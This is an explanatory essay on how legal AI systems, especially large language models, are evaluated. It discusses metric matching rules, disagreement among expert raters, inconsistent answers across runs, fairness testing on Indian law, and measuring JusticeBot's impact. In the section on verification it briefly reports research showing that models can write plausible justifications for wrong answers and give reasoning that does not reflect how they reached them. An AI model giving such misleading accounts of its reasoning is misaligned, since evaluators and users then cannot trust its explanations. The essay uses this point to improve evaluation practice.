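Large language models now dominate legal AI. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 papers on their use in law, published between March 2023 and early 2025. About 81% used quantitative metrics, most often F1. About 36% used qualitative evaluation, although the review elsewhere refers to only 28 qualitative papers, which would be 20%.

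These percentages don't show that legal researchers now routinely evaluate their systems. The review searched for papers that evaluated language models, so it was unlikely to include papers describing untested systems.

Kelsall and colleagues conclude that researchers pay too little attention to the organisations and people who would use the models. Many studies reduce legal work to sorting cases under labels such as guilty and not guilty, and only a few allow the answer "unclear". *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) makes the related argument that the legal uses we accept for AI should depend on evaluations that reflect those uses in the real world.

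Validation still applies to a language model, but scoring is harder. Split Up produced a percentage, which an evaluator could subtract from the judge's. A language model may give a correct answer in unexpected words. In one study that Kelsall and colleagues describe, precision was 35% when the answer had to match the reference text exactly, 73% when scorers accepted alternative names, and 81% with looser "fuzzy" matching. A published score can therefore depend more on the matching rule than on the model.

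Human raters can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, but they disagree with one another. In another study from the review, experienced lawyers looked for conflicting clauses in contracts and identified 43 conflicts. They agreed very little about which clauses conflicted, so one expert's answer is a poor standard, as it was with Split Up's judges.

Clear criteria can reduce this problem. Stanford Law School's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* breaks a good answer to a member of the public into separate points. These include whether it explains the person's rights, sets out steps to take, cites the law and gives contact details for a service that can help. Raters may find it easier to agree on each point than on an overall mark. But the criteria apply to the text of an answer, so a high score doesn't mean the person understood it or acted on it.

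Language models create a new difficulty for evaluators because, as Bex notes, they can be inconsistent, whereas GetAid's decision trees would always give the same result for the same facts. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. It may always fail on the same ten, in which case an agency can identify those topics and refer questions about them to a lawyer. Or it may have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Then two applicants with identical facts can get opposite advice, and the chance that ten people who ask the same question all get a correct answer is only about 35%. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from a single run, so they need to ask each question several times and report how often the answer changes, as well as the average score.

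### Verification without rules

Verification changes the most, because an evaluator can't search a language model for two rules that contradict each other. Split Up's neural networks posed this problem on a small scale, but each network had one defined task, and anyone could inspect the hierarchy of factors that connected them.

Some current systems keep that advantage. The Dutch police receive more than 60,000 complaints about online trade fraud each year. Since 2018 they have used a system, which Bex helped develop, to decide which complaints to recommend for an official report. One part of the system extracts facts from the citizen's account, and another applies rules drawn from the criminal code and police policy. An evaluator can check the rules for contradictions and separately measure how often the first part extracts the wrong facts.

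When a system is only a language model, checking the reasoning it gives can mislead evaluators. Kelsall and colleagues cite research showing that models can write plausible justifications for wrong answers, and that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Split Up's explanations also did not necessarily reflect how it reached its answers, but this was by design.

Evaluators can instead change a detail that should make no difference and test whether the model's answer stays the same. A team working on Indian law did this with caste, religion and gender. Their Legal Safety Score is the weighted harmonic mean of the model's F1 and a fairness score, which measures how consistently the model treats different groups. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is. With equal weights, an F1 of 0.9 and a fairness score of 0.5 give 0.64, compared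 with an ordinary average of 0.70. A high F1 can still offset some unfairness, so an agency would be safer setting a separate minimum for each. These tests also cover only the changes someone thought to try, whereas a checker can examine every pair of rules in a small rule base.

### Users and their surroundings

The other quadrants carry over with fewer changes. User credibility may matter even more, because GetAid asked the applicant questions, whereas a chatbot leaves the user to decide what to ask. For a 2024 study, summarised by Kelsall and colleagues, Hagan had members of the public try Google's Bard. People unfamiliar with such tools typed phrases like "Tenant rights", as they would into a search engine, and got poor answers. Researchers who write careful prompts would have missed this. Much stronger models have since replaced Bard and may handle vague questions better, but evaluators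 still need to test them with questions that ordinary people write.

Technical infrastructure now includes where the model runs and who can see the data. A law firm may be unable to send clients' documents to an outside supplier, however accurate the supplier's model is. Kelsall and colleagues praise the researchers in one contract-drafting study for choosing their model with this restriction in mind. An agency that rents a model may also have to repeat its validation each time the supplier updates the model, even if the law has stayed the same.

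Impact remains the hardest quadrant to measure. Westermann (2023) reports unusually wide public use of JusticeBot, a free Canadian website that helps landlords and tenants understand their disputes, with more than 17,000 uses. In a survey, 86% of respondents said they would recommend it. This is good evidence that many people wanted such a tool and that respondents liked it. But people who gave up halfway were probably less likely to answer, and a tenant can recommend a website without knowing whether its information was right. To find out whether JusticeBot helps, a researcher could offer it to a random half of the tenants who contact an advice service, give the others the usual leaflets, and compare how many in each group kept their homes or recovered money they were owed.
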